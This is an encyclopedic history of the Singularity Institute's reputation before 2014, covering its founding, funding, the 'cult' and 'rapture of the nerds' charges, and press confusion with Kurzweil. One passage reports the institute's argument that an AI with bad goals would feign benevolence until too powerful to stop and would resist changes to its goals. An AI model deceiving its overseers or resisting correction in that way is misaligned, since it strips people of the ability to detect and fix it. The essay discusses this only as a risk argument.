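# Outside evaluations and public reputation of the Singularity Institute before 2014

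## What the Singularity Institute was and what it asked people to believe

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American nonprofit that began work in 2000. Its staff came to argue that machines would become far more intelligent than people and could wipe out humanity unless someone first worked out how to give them the right goals. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. Until then it had a handful of staff and little standing in universities, but it drew a good deal of outside judgment. Some critics called it a cult, while Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave it $125,000 in one year.

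### Founding and first purpose

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* on the Timelines wiki. The Atkinses funded it, and Yudkowsky supplied the ideas. He was 20, had never attended college, and had spent several years writing about how to bring on the "Singularity".

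He used the word to mean the creation of an intelligence greater than any human one. The comparison is with the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics cannot predict what happens. The institute's website explained that people similarly cannot predict a future that contains minds smarter than their own.

Seven months before the founding, Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) set out how to reach the Singularity. Programmers would write a "seed AI", a program that was at first less intelligent than a person but could redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time. He wanted this done by 2010, and preferably by 2005, because he thought that nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to kill everyone, and that a superhuman AI was the best hope of preventing it. The AI therefore had to come first. A nonprofit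 would pay one or two developers to begin with, and a couple of dozen people once it found a major sponsor. He expected most of the money to come eventually from Silicon Valley millionaires, and this proved largely right.

Yudkowsky did not yet see the AI itself as a danger. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, Yudkowsky (2008) reconstructed his earlier reasoning. If life has no meaning, no choice is better than any other, so that possibility can be ignored. If life does have meaning, philosophers have failed for millennia to say what it is, so people should build something smart enough to find out. If that machine then destroyed humanity, either this was the right thing to do or there was no right thing to do. He later found many flaws in this reasoning, mainly the assumption that an argument strong enough to move any possible mind must be what human beings mean by "right".

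The institute's early public statements were therefore about creating the Singularity. When it obtained tax-exempt status in April 2001, Yudkowsky (2001) announced that its long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity". Its website still described it as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity" in April 2004, when the blogger Nova (2004) copied the statement.

### The turn to safety

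In June 2001, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky 2001) described how one might design a benevolent AI. "Friendly AI" became the institute's name for a machine whose goals are designed to make its actions good for humanity. At the time, it was a fallback in case a superintelligence did not become moral on its own. Yudkowsky still planned to start coding as soon as the money arrived, and in July the institute launched a programming language, Flare, to help with the work.

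The second stage came in late 2002. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled looking back at his proposals from the 1990s and seeing what they would have done if anyone had managed to carry them out. He decided he had to stop and admit he was not ready to write code. The institute cancelled Flare in 2003. Yudkowsky later called everything he had written up to 2002 completely obsolete on his website.

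The tax forms suggest that this turn changed the order of work more than the ambition. The mission on them was "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" until 2006. From 2007 it was to develop "safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and from 2010 to develop the theory of such a system. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can do.) Even the 2013 wording kept the option of building one "as necessary". In 2008 the institute also gave a grant to OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the institute's director of research, Ben Goertzel. That year, outsiders could see the founder explaining why he was not ready to write code while the director of research led a project that was writing it. Critics who described the institute as a group trying to build a superhuman machine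 had grounds for doing so, though they often missed the condition that safety had to come first.

### The argument

By 2010 the case had a fairly settled form, which Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, laid out in a few pages. It comes down to five steps:

1. Machines may one day surpass people at intellectual work, including the work of designing AI.
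2. A machine that can do this could improve itself, and could quickly become far more capable than any human being.
3. Its goals will not be good for people by default.
4. It will tend to keep whatever goals it starts with.
5. So somebody has to work out how to design good goals before anyone builds the machine.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that nobody knew how to build a human-level AI and that nobody could be confident of seeing one within a few decades. But they also held that nobody could rule it out, and they thought the stakes were high enough to prepare for an early arrival. The field calls these stakes an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future.

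The idea of runaway self-improvement comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 named it the "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote that each improvement makes an AI better at finding further improvements, which speeds up the process, but that the easy improvements come first, which may slow it down. They expected the first effect to be stronger, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck, so that by the time someone wrote the right program, there might be enough spare hardware to run many fast copies of it. They also admitted that the rate was hard to estimate. The rate matters because if the rise took decades, people would have time to notice a machine with bad goals and correct it, and the problem would be much less urgent.

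Yudkowsky and colleagues worried that an AI would be indifferent to people. Newcomers misread this claim about goals more often than the others, because films have taught them to expect robots that hate their makers. An AI with almost any goal can use energy and materials to pursue it, and people need the same energy and materials to live. The institute's writers usually put this in terms of a utility function, a rule that scores possible outcomes so that an agent can aim for the highest score. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, later summarised the argument in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). In his summary, the things that humans value are a tiny subset of what is possible, so a utility function that nobody has taken great care over will leave them out. Testing might not reveal the problem, since a machine with bad goals would have a reason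 to act benevolently until it was too powerful to stop.

Yudkowsky and colleagues used an analogy to argue that an AI would tend to keep its goals. Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that made him want to, because he judges the pill by his current values. In the same way, an AI that can foresee the effect of rewriting itself should avoid rewrites that change its goals. This is a threat if the goals are bad, but it was also the institute's main source of hope, because a machine that started out Friendly would try to remain so. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought it might be possible to guarantee what a machine is trying to do, but not what it will achieve. For example, inspecting Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, cannot show that it will win a given game, but might show that it searches for winning positions and not losing ones.

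Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that a list of rules could not adequately specify an AI's goals, because human values are complicated and people cannot identify them by introspection. Values also change, in their view mostly for the better, so an AI given the explicit morality of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested a machine that would learn what people value by studying them, and would do what those people would ask for if they knew more and could think longer. This was a direction for research, and they did not yet have a method. They considered the main alternative, global restriction of the technology, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had proposed in 2000, but rejected it because the benefits of AI and the competition to get them would make a treaty very hard to enforce.

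Someone who accepted all five steps would still have no reason to give the institute money unless they also believed that useful work was possible long before anyone knew what an AGI would look like, and that this group in particular could do it. Yudkowsky and colleagues said little about the second point beyond listing their papers and programmes. They conceded that they were too small to do the research themselves and offered to "get the ball rolling". Much of the outside criticism was about these two beliefs, even when it seemed to be about machines.

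### People, money and daily work

Yudkowsky was the chief writer and researcher throughout. Tyler Emerson managed the institute as executive director from 2004 to early 2009, and under him it moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. Michael Vassar became president in February 2009 and left in 2012 to found a medical advice company. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011, was executive director by November of that year, and stayed in that post until 2015.

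The Singularity Institute was tiny at first and never became large. According to *SIAI—An Examination* (Reinhart, 2011), a study of its tax filings by a reader of its work with no affiliation to it, the institute had about $32,450 at the end of 2004. From December 2005 to February 2006, Thiel matched other people's gifts up to $100,000. In 2007, three donors (Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra) gave a total of $323,000. Within three years the institute had gone from something like a hobby to a charity with several hundred thousand dollars a year, most of it from a few rich people. In 2011 its offices were four apartments in downtown Berkeley. Even in October 2013, in a conversation published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky named only three colleagues as running all the administration and the workshops.

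People at the institute mostly wrote and organised. In 2003 Yudkowsky told a mailing list that the institute needed "extremely bright programmers" and that he hoped to attract them with a book on how to think rationally. The book seems to have become the Sequences, a long series of essays on reasoning, science and AI that he finished in April 2009. He published them first on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog started by the economist Robin Hanson, and then on LessWrong, the discussion site he opened in February 2009. This recruiting plan is why a charity for artificial intelligence spent years on essays about human error. Most outsiders therefore came to know the institute through its founder's essays.

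The others encountered the institute through the Singularity Summit, a public conference it held every year from 2006 to 2012. The institute started the Summit with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose books had popularized the word Singularity. Admission was free until 2008, and by 2010 the event made a surplus. The talks covered much more than Friendly AI. Speakers in 2010 included James Randi, a magician who debunked psychics, and Irene Pepperberg, who studies parrot cognition. In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit to Singularity University, a separate school that Kurzweil had co-founded. One supporter remarked at the time that the event had always been off-topic for the institute.

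Research took up a smaller share of the time. From 2009 a Visiting Fellows programme brought in students to write papers and talks. Reinhart's list of that year's output included "Arms Control and Intelligence Explosions" by Carl Shulman, a talk on long-range forecasting by Anna Salamon, and a mathematical paper by Peter de Blanc on whether expected utility converges for a universal AI. Most items on the list were presentations at conferences on computing and philosophy or at the institute's own Summit. Early in 2011, according to interview notes held by Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was turning the Sequences into two books, and the staff planned a panel of experts to sort out the literature on subjects such as diet.

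### Why it was hard to judge, and who tried

Outsiders had little evidence for judging whether the institute's work was succeeding. The event it hoped to influence might be decades away, and there was no software to inspect because Yudkowsky thought the responsible course was to write none. From outside, prudence would have looked much the same as an inability to produce anything. Yudkowsky knew his position hurt his standing among AI researchers, and wrote that when you say you are not ready to write code, "your status drops like a depleted uranium balloon". One commenter under that essay replied that the position was a comfortable one, since nobody could ever test his ideas or assess any product of them. Another, the AI researcher Shane Legg, thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things.

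There were also almost no peers to ask. The reading list at the end of the 2010 paper has six works by four authors, including Yudkowsky, and three of the six are by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. The word "Singularity" misled people because many used it, as Kurzweil did, to mean a general speeding up of technology, which is a different claim from Good's. The science journalist John Horgan admitted in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* that a 2008 interview had gone badly because he took Yudkowsky for a Kurzweil disciple.

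People who judged the institute relied on very different evidence. Bloggers drew on its essays and the behaviour of the people who admired them. Scholars of religion compared talk of a coming Singularity with older prophecies of the end of the world. Journalists went to the Summit. Donors gave their own money, though not always with close knowledge of the work. In the transcript by Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype and a supporter of the institute, said that he knew little of its research output and valued it mainly for having pointed out the problem of Friendly AI.

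Of these judges, only GiveWell assessed charities as its regular work. Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld had founded it in 2007 to decide which charities to recommend and to publish their reasons. Its readers kept asking about the institute, and in June 2010 GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) gave some first impressions based on two blogs and a conversation with Vassar.

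## The charge that it was a cult or a substitute religion

By 2007 Dale Carrico, who taught aesthetic and political theory, was attacking people he called "Robot Cultists" on his blog, Amor Mundi, and he had been making similar charges for years. His targets were transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape human limits such as ageing and death, and especially the "Singularitarians" among them, who expected a Singularity or worked to bring one about. The Singularity Institute was one of several targets. His usual examples were Kurzweil, the nanotechnology writer Eric Drexler, the roboticist Hans Moravec and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigns for research to end ageing.

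Calling a group a cult can be a claim about what its members believe or about how they treat one another. Either can be true without the other. For example, people can believe a forecast that sounds like a prophecy without obeying a guru. The two claims need different evidence, but Carrico and most people who repeated the charge did not separate them.

### Carrico's three superlatives

Alongside his insults, Carrico made an argument against what he called "Superlativity". In *More on Superlativity* (2007), on Amor Mundi, he defined it by three habits, which he thought reinforced one another. People fix on an idealised distant future and neglect present problems. They attach to technology a kind of hope and dread that used to belong mostly to religion. And they identify with one particular future, much as one identifies with a nation, instead of deliberating about it.

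A month later, in Amor Mundi's *A Superlative Schema* (2007), he matched the things transhumanists wanted with the traditional attributes of God:

| Attribute of God | Transhumanist version | Ordinary work it leans on |
|---|---|---|
| Knows everything | Superintelligence | Science and other well-founded knowledge |
| Can do anything | Enhanced powers, above all superlongevity | Health care |
| Perfectly good | Superabundance | Public investment and private enterprise |

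Theologians have never managed to fit these attributes together. A being that can do anything, for instance, seems unable to know everything in advance. Carrico thought that futurists had shrunk the impossible attributes until they sounded like something an engineer might build. On his account the religious wish supplies the excitement, real medicine and real computing supply the plausibility, and underneath lies a fear of being mortal and of depending on other people. (The match between perfect goodness and material plenty is loose, and he did not do much to tighten it.)

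Michael Anissimov, a transhumanist blogger who by 2011 was working for the institute, replied that the three superlatives were "a perfect summary of what we want and need". He wrote that reaching them would be very hard but seemed inevitable if civilization kept progressing and did not destroy itself, so he saw no reason not to try.

Carrico replied on Amor Mundi that they were not goals. He thought that hoping to live for thousands of years had no effect on what anyone did, except to mark them as a member of a group. He told Anissimov that if the superlatives only meant better medicine, software and manufacturing, nearly everybody already favoured them and nobody needed a movement to say so. If they meant something more, he argued, they had diverged from what the people doing the actual work were doing.

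This objection works fairly well against Anissimov's list but less well against the institute's own argument that ordinary AI research could end in disaster and that the people doing it were not preparing. That claim is neither a platitude nor a wish, and it changed the institute's work by leading Yudkowsky to stop trying to write an AI. Carrico could have answered that an AI institute that writes no AI supports his view, since he thought superlative talk drew people away from technical work.

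Carrico's complaint was about politics, not faith as such. He said he would have left the "Robot Cultists" alone if they had presented their ideas as poetry or science fiction, but he held that these ideas had a "disproportionate and deranging influence" on how the public decides about technology, a phrase reprinted in the P2P Foundation's *The necessary critique of transhumanism*. He took one example from the computer scientist Jaron Lanier: word processors "correct" things that are not errors because programmers are looking forward to machines with real judgment. Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist, told Carrico that his own beliefs about a distant superintelligence had no bearing on his views about health care or network security. The word-processor example is weak, since a programmer can write an irritating feature without any opinion about the Singularity. Carrico was more convincing when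 he said that a vivid far-off scenario can crowd out duller present ones, though he did not measure how much the institute, with its handful of staff, had done this.

The most important exchange came in the comments under the September 2007 post, where an anonymous commenter asked Carrico whether he had any criticism of Singularity predictions that was about the world rather than the people who held them. Carrico gave none. In *Superlative Strategery* (2009), on Amor Mundi, he made this a principle: those who make extraordinary claims must persuade the sceptics, and arguing the details with them gives them credibility they have not earned. He told his opponents to check a citation index, which would show that scientists did not take their authorities seriously. The point about the burden of proof is fair, and the point about citations was fair at the time, but neither is a reason to think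 the forecast false. One of his allies, commenting under another post, insisted that he had never said the predictions could not come true.

Other critics did argue about how the machines would behave. *Waiting for our post-singularity robot overlords* (2011), a reply to Anissimov by the programmer Greg Fish on World of Weird Things, compares the Singularity to the Rapture in its first paragraph and then drops the subject. Fish went on to argue that a chess robot could not resist being switched off unless somebody had written the code that let it. A better argument or an experiment could settle whether he was right.

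### Where "rapture of the nerds" came from

Many evangelical Protestants believe in the Rapture, an event in which Christ takes believers up to heaven and leaves everyone else behind. People usually credit the Scottish novelist Ken MacLeod with the joke that the Singularity is "the rapture of the nerds". In *The Cassini Division* (1998), his narrator, Ellen Ngwethu, uses a version of it to mock the Outwarders, people who have given up their bodies to become machine minds.

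MacLeod has denied coining the phrase. His friend Charles Stross supported this in a 2012 online discussion of *The Rapture of the Nerds*, a novel Stross had just published with Cory Doctorow (*Cory Doctorow and Charlie Stross*, Doctorow, Lebkowsky and Newcomb 2012). Stross said that MacLeod had picked the phrase up somewhere else, but he could not remember where.

The comparison to the rapture most likely began among the people it mocked. Red Herring (1999), a technology business magazine, reported that the Extropians "jokingly refer" to the coming upheaval as "the technorapture". The Extropians were a mostly Californian network of libertarian transhumanists that Max More had helped to found, and Yudkowsky wrote on their mailing list before his institute existed. They were also used to being called a cult. *The Tomorrow People* (McClellan, 1995), a cover story for the British newspaper The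 Observer, introduced them as a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult". An online guide to popular culture listed them as a "mini-cult" of fewer than 500 people, and someone posted the entry to the Extropians' own mailing list as *Re: Extropian cult listing*.

The institute inherited both labels from its founder's circle. Critics had called that circle a cult and a substitute religion before the institute had published anything, which is evidence that the labels were not a response to the institute's conduct.

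Not all the Extropians took offence. Hanson (2000), in *MacLeod's Cassini Division*, told the list that "people like us are clearly the bad guys" in the novel and that it was interesting to learn what their worst crimes were. Another reader pointed out online that the nerds in the book turn out to be right, because they do get their Rapture. The science-fiction writer Rudy Rucker had less patience with the Rapture joke. According to Gizmodo's *Kiss My Singularity, Says Author Rudy Rucker*, he called it "a defensive move", a way to dismiss an idea by sneering at the people who hold it.

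Doctorow had been less sure in a 2005 profile of Kurzweil, which the Lifeboat Foundation hosts. He wrote that he still could not tell whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief system, since it had "all the trappings of spirituality". First Things' *The Rapture and the Singularity Have Much in Common* (2011), published the day before the date in May that the radio preacher Harold Camping had set for the end times, listed similarities between the two, including that believers expect both at a particular moment and that both rest on faith in things not yet seen. By then journalists were also freely comparing the Singularity to religion.

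### The scholarly version

Scholars of religion made the comparison with more care and less contempt. The best known is Robert Geraci, whose book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010) argued that popular books on robotics and AI carry over the structure of ancient Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing. In both, the present world is a place of alienation where ignorance and weak bodies hold people back, but a transformed world is coming soon in which the faithful will have new and better bodies. In the modern version, the new body is a machine or a computer simulation, and evolution or technical progress guarantees the outcome. Geraci also spent time among roboticists at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, and thought that such promises helped the field win prestige and money.

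He noted that people in Japan often think about robots quite differently, so the Western picture is one option among several. He wanted the public to debate the religious part of that picture openly and was not trying to refute anybody. His case rests on Moravec and Kurzweil and treats the institute only marginally, which affects how far it applies to the institute. Moravec and Kurzweil look forward to uploading, the copying of a human mind into a computer, and they treat the transformation as more or less assured. In the institute's mature argument, extinction was the default outcome and nothing guaranteed a good result.

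Amarnath Amarasingam had made a related proposal in 2008, in the *Journal of Contemporary Religion*. He suggested studying futurology as a "new religious movement", a term scholars of religion use for young groups, partly to avoid the insult in "cult". He drew mainly on books by popular futurists, including Kurzweil. Scholars can use such books to describe a literature and its audience, but not to show how people at the Singularity Institute treated each other.

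The religion journal *Zygon* later published a set of papers on transhumanism, including Tirosh-Samuelson's *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*. The main example was again Kurzweil, whose 2005 book one contributor compared with popular Christian writing about the end times. James Hughes's paper may be the most telling because he is a transhumanist himself. In *The Politics of Transhumanism and the Techno-Millennial Imagination, 1626–2030*, he wrote that transhumanism is a modern expression of very old wishes to transform human life, which people could express only through religion and magic before the Enlightenment. He did not think this religious ancestry discredited transhumanism.

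Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher and logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, questioned the grounds for belief in the Singularity rather than what the belief looked like. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic*, Bringsjord and Bringsjord (2011) classified the grounds for believing in things that are "at once weighty and unseen", which can include rational argument and empirical evidence. They found neither behind belief in the Singularity, and concluded that its believers are fideists, people who believe on faith alone. They added that even within religion, thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz had regarded fideism as wishful thinking.

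The full chapter, which they wrote with Paul Bello, came out in the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. It states that its conclusion is about the believers and leaves open whether the Singularity will happen. The belief it names is the "machine intelligence explosion", which was much more the institute's version of the idea than Kurzweil's.

Even so, "fideist" fits the institute badly. A fideist relies on faith instead of argument, and the institute had published a five-step argument, so the fair criticism is that the argument was weak. The institute's writers also claimed only that nobody could rule out an early arrival and that the stakes justified preparing. This reasoning is closer to Pascal's wager than to faith, and later critics found problems with it.

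### How the accused replied

Yudkowsky took up the subject in December 2007 in a series of essays on *Overcoming Bias*. In "Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult" he argued that people naturally favour their own side, come to admire its central idea more and more, and grow hostile to those who doubt it. He concluded that any group with a cause will drift towards cultishness, however good the cause, unless its members keep working against it. His opening example was an allegation that senior administrators of Wikipedia, which has no doctrine about the end of the world, had become obsessed with banning its critics. He warned that calling the cause "rationality" was no protection, and followed with an essay on the circle around Ayn Rand, which had prided itself on reason.

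"Cultish Countercultishness" describes newcomers who come across an unusual group, nervously ask whether it is a cult, and want someone to reassure them. The essay criticizes this approach for encouraging people to react to strangeness instead of looking at whether the group's ideas are true and what the group does.

These essays concede more than a simple denial would have, but they are weak evidence about the institute, because a leader who wanted to protect himself from the charge could also have written them. They are useful mainly because they treat the charge as a matter of degree, which an outsider can check, rather than a yes-or-no question. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky in Scientific American whether he was religious, Yudkowsky said no, and that humanity should treat religion as a mistake and say "Oops".

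Other defenders disputed the Rapture comparison, including Steven Kaas, a blogger in the same circle, in a post called "Rapture of the Nerds, Not". One defender on LessWrong attributed the whole impression to "pattern completion", in which people notice a few familiar features, fill in the rest, and become convinced that Singularitarians think only believers will be saved.

Carrico also had critics who shared his dislike of transhumanism. A writer for The New Atlantis, a journal generally hostile to the movement, judged the cult comparison "not entirely wrong, but mostly", and thought repeating "Robot Cultists" made Carrico sound as insular as his targets. Anissimov made a similar charge against the other side, dismissing an argument on the journal's blog as religious. The writer he had criticised called this intellectually lazy.

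### Does it matter that the forecast resembles prophecy?

How strong the resemblance is depends on whose forecast one has in mind:

| | The Rapture | Kurzweil | The institute in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Soon; some preachers name a day | About 2045 | No date |
| Cause | God | Steadily accelerating technology | An AI that improves its own design |
| Expected result | Believers go to heaven | People merge with machines and may live indefinitely | Extinction, unless the AI has good goals |
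| Who benefits | Believers | Those who live to see it | Everyone or no one |
| What to do | Repent | Stay healthy until it comes | Work out how to design the goals |

The institute's column has the least in common with the Rapture, but its defenders exaggerated the difference. They often said that a religion tells people to wait while the institute told them to work, but one LessWrong commenter observed that some doomsday groups also think their members must act to bring on the end or make it go well. Carrico described superlative talk as expressing dread as well as ecstasy, so his criticism also covers forecasts of extinction. The institute's first plan, to bring on the Singularity by 2010 as a rescue from other dangers, fits his account much better than its later plan does.

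Even if the resemblance to religion is granted, it does not make the forecast false. People can want something for religious reasons and be right that it is coming, as people who dreamed of flying were. One LessWrong reader said that if the Singularity was a religion, it was the only one with a plausible mechanism of action. The resemblance does affect how much weight to give other people's conviction. If a story appeals to people whether or not it is true, believers' fervour is poor evidence for it, and a careful listener should look only at the argument. A sceptic's confidence also deserves some discount, since it is comfortable to dismiss a threat as religion. Either way, I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines needs an answer on its merits.

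The record of failed prophecies is a better argument. Every predicted date for the end of the world has so far passed without it. Part of that record is worthless as evidence, because nobody would be around to note a success. The rest shows that reading scripture for dates does not work, which has little bearing on a forecast reached in another way. Earlier forecasts about AI are a more apt comparison, and they have also failed. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Good thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century. Yudkowsky's target of 2010 was also missed. These failures are a strong reason to distrust confident dates, including Kurzweil's and those Yudkowsky gave in 2000. They have much less force against the 2010 paper, which gave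 no date.

The comparison continued after the institute changed its name. In 2026 the philosopher Émile Torres was applying it to the ideology behind the AI industry as a whole. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026), Torres found echoes of the Rapture in the Singularity and of the last judgment in AI apocalypse, and Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard, called the ideology more influential than most of the world's religions. The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the Intelligence Age* (2026) observes that Torres uses the term "secular religion" to arouse suspicion, by implying that the community only pretends to be guided by logic and science alone. That is a fair account of Carrico's use as well, and the anonymous commenter's 2007 request for an argument about the world applies to both.

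### Did the group behave like a cult?

In the Amor Mundi post *Superlative Church* (2007), Carrico called it well documented that "gurus and followers" were unusually common among Extropians, Singularitarians and transhumanists. The post describes no incident at the institute, and he said in it that his real interest was in general tendencies. One commenter complained that he had not explained why being like a cult was bad, and said that one should judge a group by what it does, not by how it is organised. Another replied with a definition Carrico had left out, that cults are authoritarian in that they encourage followers to give up independent thought and judgment. This partly answers the complaint, since a group that punishes doubt will be slow to notice when it is doing the wrong thing.

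The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who studied thought reform in China, offered a fuller test for cults in 1981. His three criteria were a charismatic leader who becomes an object of worship, coercive persuasion, and exploitation of members by those in charge. Another possible criterion is what a person loses by leaving.

There is very little evidence of coercion. The institute had no membership or vows, only a few staff, some donors, some visiting students and a large number of readers, most of whom never met anyone from it and could stop reading whenever they liked. Working out of a few Berkeley apartments probably blurred the line between colleagues and friends, as it does in many start-ups. None of the critics, including Carrico, produced a case of the institute cutting someone off from family or taking control of their money. Whether donors got value for their gifts is a separate question,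 since a charity can waste money without exploiting anyone.

The charge has some substance where it concerns the leader. Yudkowsky was the founder, the chief researcher and the writer who had brought most newcomers in, and people who arrive after reading hundreds of essays by one man are likely to agree with him already. There was plenty of admiration for him, some of it tongue in cheek, as when readers in 2009 swapped "Eliezer Yudkowsky Facts" modeled on jokes about the action star Chuck Norris. The worst episode came in July 2010, when he deleted a post and banned discussion of it. He was a dominant founder with too few equals around him, which is a weakness in a research group. But strangers and colleagues disagreed with him in public all the time, often directly under his own essays, as Shane Legg did in 2008. Karnofsky published his long case against funding the institute on LessWrong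 in 2012.

Leaving the institute could have been hard even if nobody pressured people to stay. Someone who believes that the survival of humanity depends on a few people's work will struggle to walk away from that work, or to refuse when a colleague asks for another sacrifice. This is the best reason to worry about a group with the institute's beliefs, and it would apply even if all those beliefs were true. In the cases on record before 2014, though, people left without much trouble. Ben Goertzel, the former director of research, published a blog post in October 2010 called "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)", and in 2012 Muehlhauser held a long public dialogue with him about their disagreements. When Vassar left that same year for his medical company, Tallinn joined him in it.

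## How journalists portrayed it

Journalists who likened the Singularity to a religion were usually writing about Ray Kurzweil, and many of their readers came to think the institute was his. Between 2006 and 2013, reporters often gave the institute a paragraph or two in a story about him. Kurzweil and the institute disagreed about when the Singularity would come and how it would likely turn out, so a reporter could describe Kurzweil accurately and still give readers nearly the opposite of the institute's view.

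### The wrong Singularity

*Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a post by Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who blogs as mathbabe, shows the whole confusion. It begins with a newspaper interview of Kurzweil, who thought he would live forever and had just taken a job at Google. It then turns to the Singularity Institute, transhumanism and LessWrong, which O'Neil treated as parts of one ideology. She wrote that much of her research came from a 2010 New York Times article about the institute's opening, which showed its close relationship with Google's founders. She ended by asking what would happen when people who believed in the Singularity also controlled a powerful company.

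The Times article was about Singularity University. Ashlee Vance, in *Merely Human?*, had reported that Google's co-founder Larry Page helped set up the school in 2008 and that Google had given it more than $250,000. According to Scientific American's *Singularity University*, Peter Diamandis, a promoter of private spaceflight, got the idea for the school from a book by Kurzweil. Tuition was $25,000 for nine weeks. O'Neil also quoted the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge, who in 1993 had imagined giving people who stayed human the appearance of being "masters of godlike slaves". She asked whether this was the plan for everyone else. Vinge had spoken at the institute's Summit, but the idea was his, not the institute's.

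Readers corrected her in the comments. One who knew the institute's staff wrote that Kurzweil, Vinge and Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, would each refuse to endorse the others' statements. Kurzweil thought the singularity was inevitable, predictable and benign. Vinge thought it was probable, but with effects so unpredictable that trying to steer it was pointless. Muehlhauser thought it was probable and could be disastrous, so somebody had to make sure the first superintelligent machine had the right goals. A Google employee who had once taken a month off to work at the institute added that the institute and the university were entirely separate. He said Google had no official connection with the institute, though it had plenty of unofficial ones because the Bay Area's technical world is small. Even a commenter who called LessWrong "definitely a cult" thought she had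 misrepresented the institute's position.

One of O'Neil's complaints still stands. Muehlhauser had written that most people could best help save the world by giving money to an organization like his, and that a philanthropic banker could do more good than a charity worker or researcher. She called this "creepy elitism". She quoted him accurately, and the quotation had nothing to do with Kurzweil or Google. The commenter who knew the staff replied that anyone with a cause they think important will ask for money, and that the staff's standard of living was between that of a mathematics graduate student and an ordinary Bay Area programmer. This is a reasonable reply to the suspicion that they were getting rich, but the advice still sounds self-serving from the head of a charity.

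### Why the mistake was so easy

The word "singularity" had too many meanings. In a 2007 essay for the institute's blog, Yudkowsky sorted its users into three schools. Kurzweil's school holds that technological change accelerates along a smooth curve that one can extend to predict dates. Vinge's holds that nobody can see past the arrival of minds smarter than ours. Good's holds that a machine able to improve itself will set off an intelligence explosion. The institute made Good's argument, but it had explained the word in Vinge's sense on its website and featured Kurzweil at its conference.

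Yudkowsky's views differed greatly from Kurzweil's, as he explained years later to John Horgan in Scientific American. He did not think anyone could use Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, to predict when AI would arrive, because he thought the missing piece was software. He doubted that the first superhuman intelligence would come from people merging with machines. He also thought that life had changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010, which is close to the opposite of Kurzweil's premise.

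Most reporters met the institute at the Singularity Summit, where they heard more about immortality than about the institute's own beliefs. In October 2009 more than 800 people came to the fourth Summit, at the 92nd Street Y in New York, and a weekend ticket cost $498. Myers (2009), in *Machine Intelligence*, a report for Forbes, called the speakers "well-known tech soothsayers" and listed Kurzweil first, with Aubrey de Grey on ageing and the philosopher David Chalmers further down. The science writer Carl Zimmer, in *Can You Live Forever*, adapted from a piece for Playboy, described Chalmers asking whether a mind copied into a computer would still be the same person, and the audience breaking into fierce applause when Kurzweil appeared.

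Zimmer also called Kurzweil "director" of the institute, which was half true. Kurzweil was a director in the sense that he sat on the board, but Michael Vassar ran the institute. *The Intelligent Universe*, a long article in the Canadian magazine Maisonneuve in August 2010, has the best account of how Kurzweil became involved. Yudkowsky used to challenge him from the audience at futurist meetings, asking whether the Singularity was good or bad and what people could do about it. He told his own mailing list that Kurzweil was using the Singularity's name to sell the idea that progress would carry on as before. Kurzweil later joined the institute as an adviser and then became a board member. According to the article, he gained a link to the activists, and the institute gained his fame and connections. The association also led people to mistake the institute for his.

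### Horgan in 2008

John Horgan's criticism is a good test of how much the confusion mattered, because he had a serious argument and aimed it at Kurzweil's version of the singularity. It appeared in June 2008 in a special issue of IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine. The editors wrote in *Waiting for the Rapture* that, with a few exceptions, they had chosen contributors who were not on record for or against "singularity dogma". The title and the word "dogma" suggest that the editors themselves were skeptical.

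Horgan (2008), in *The Consciousness Conundrum*, criticized a popular calculation that computers would soon be faster than the brain. The brain has about a quadrillion connections between its cells, so if each carries ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. Horgan agreed that supercomputers would probably pass that number within a decade, but objected that the calculation treats those signals as all the brain does, when neuroscientists did not know how a brain produces a mind. The Nobel laureate Eric Kandel told him that "no one has the foggiest notion". Horgan concluded, in a passage that The Dish's *The Singularity* (2008) reprinted, that the Singularity was a religious vision and not a scientific one. He thought engineers and scientists should be working on problems such as poverty and climate change.

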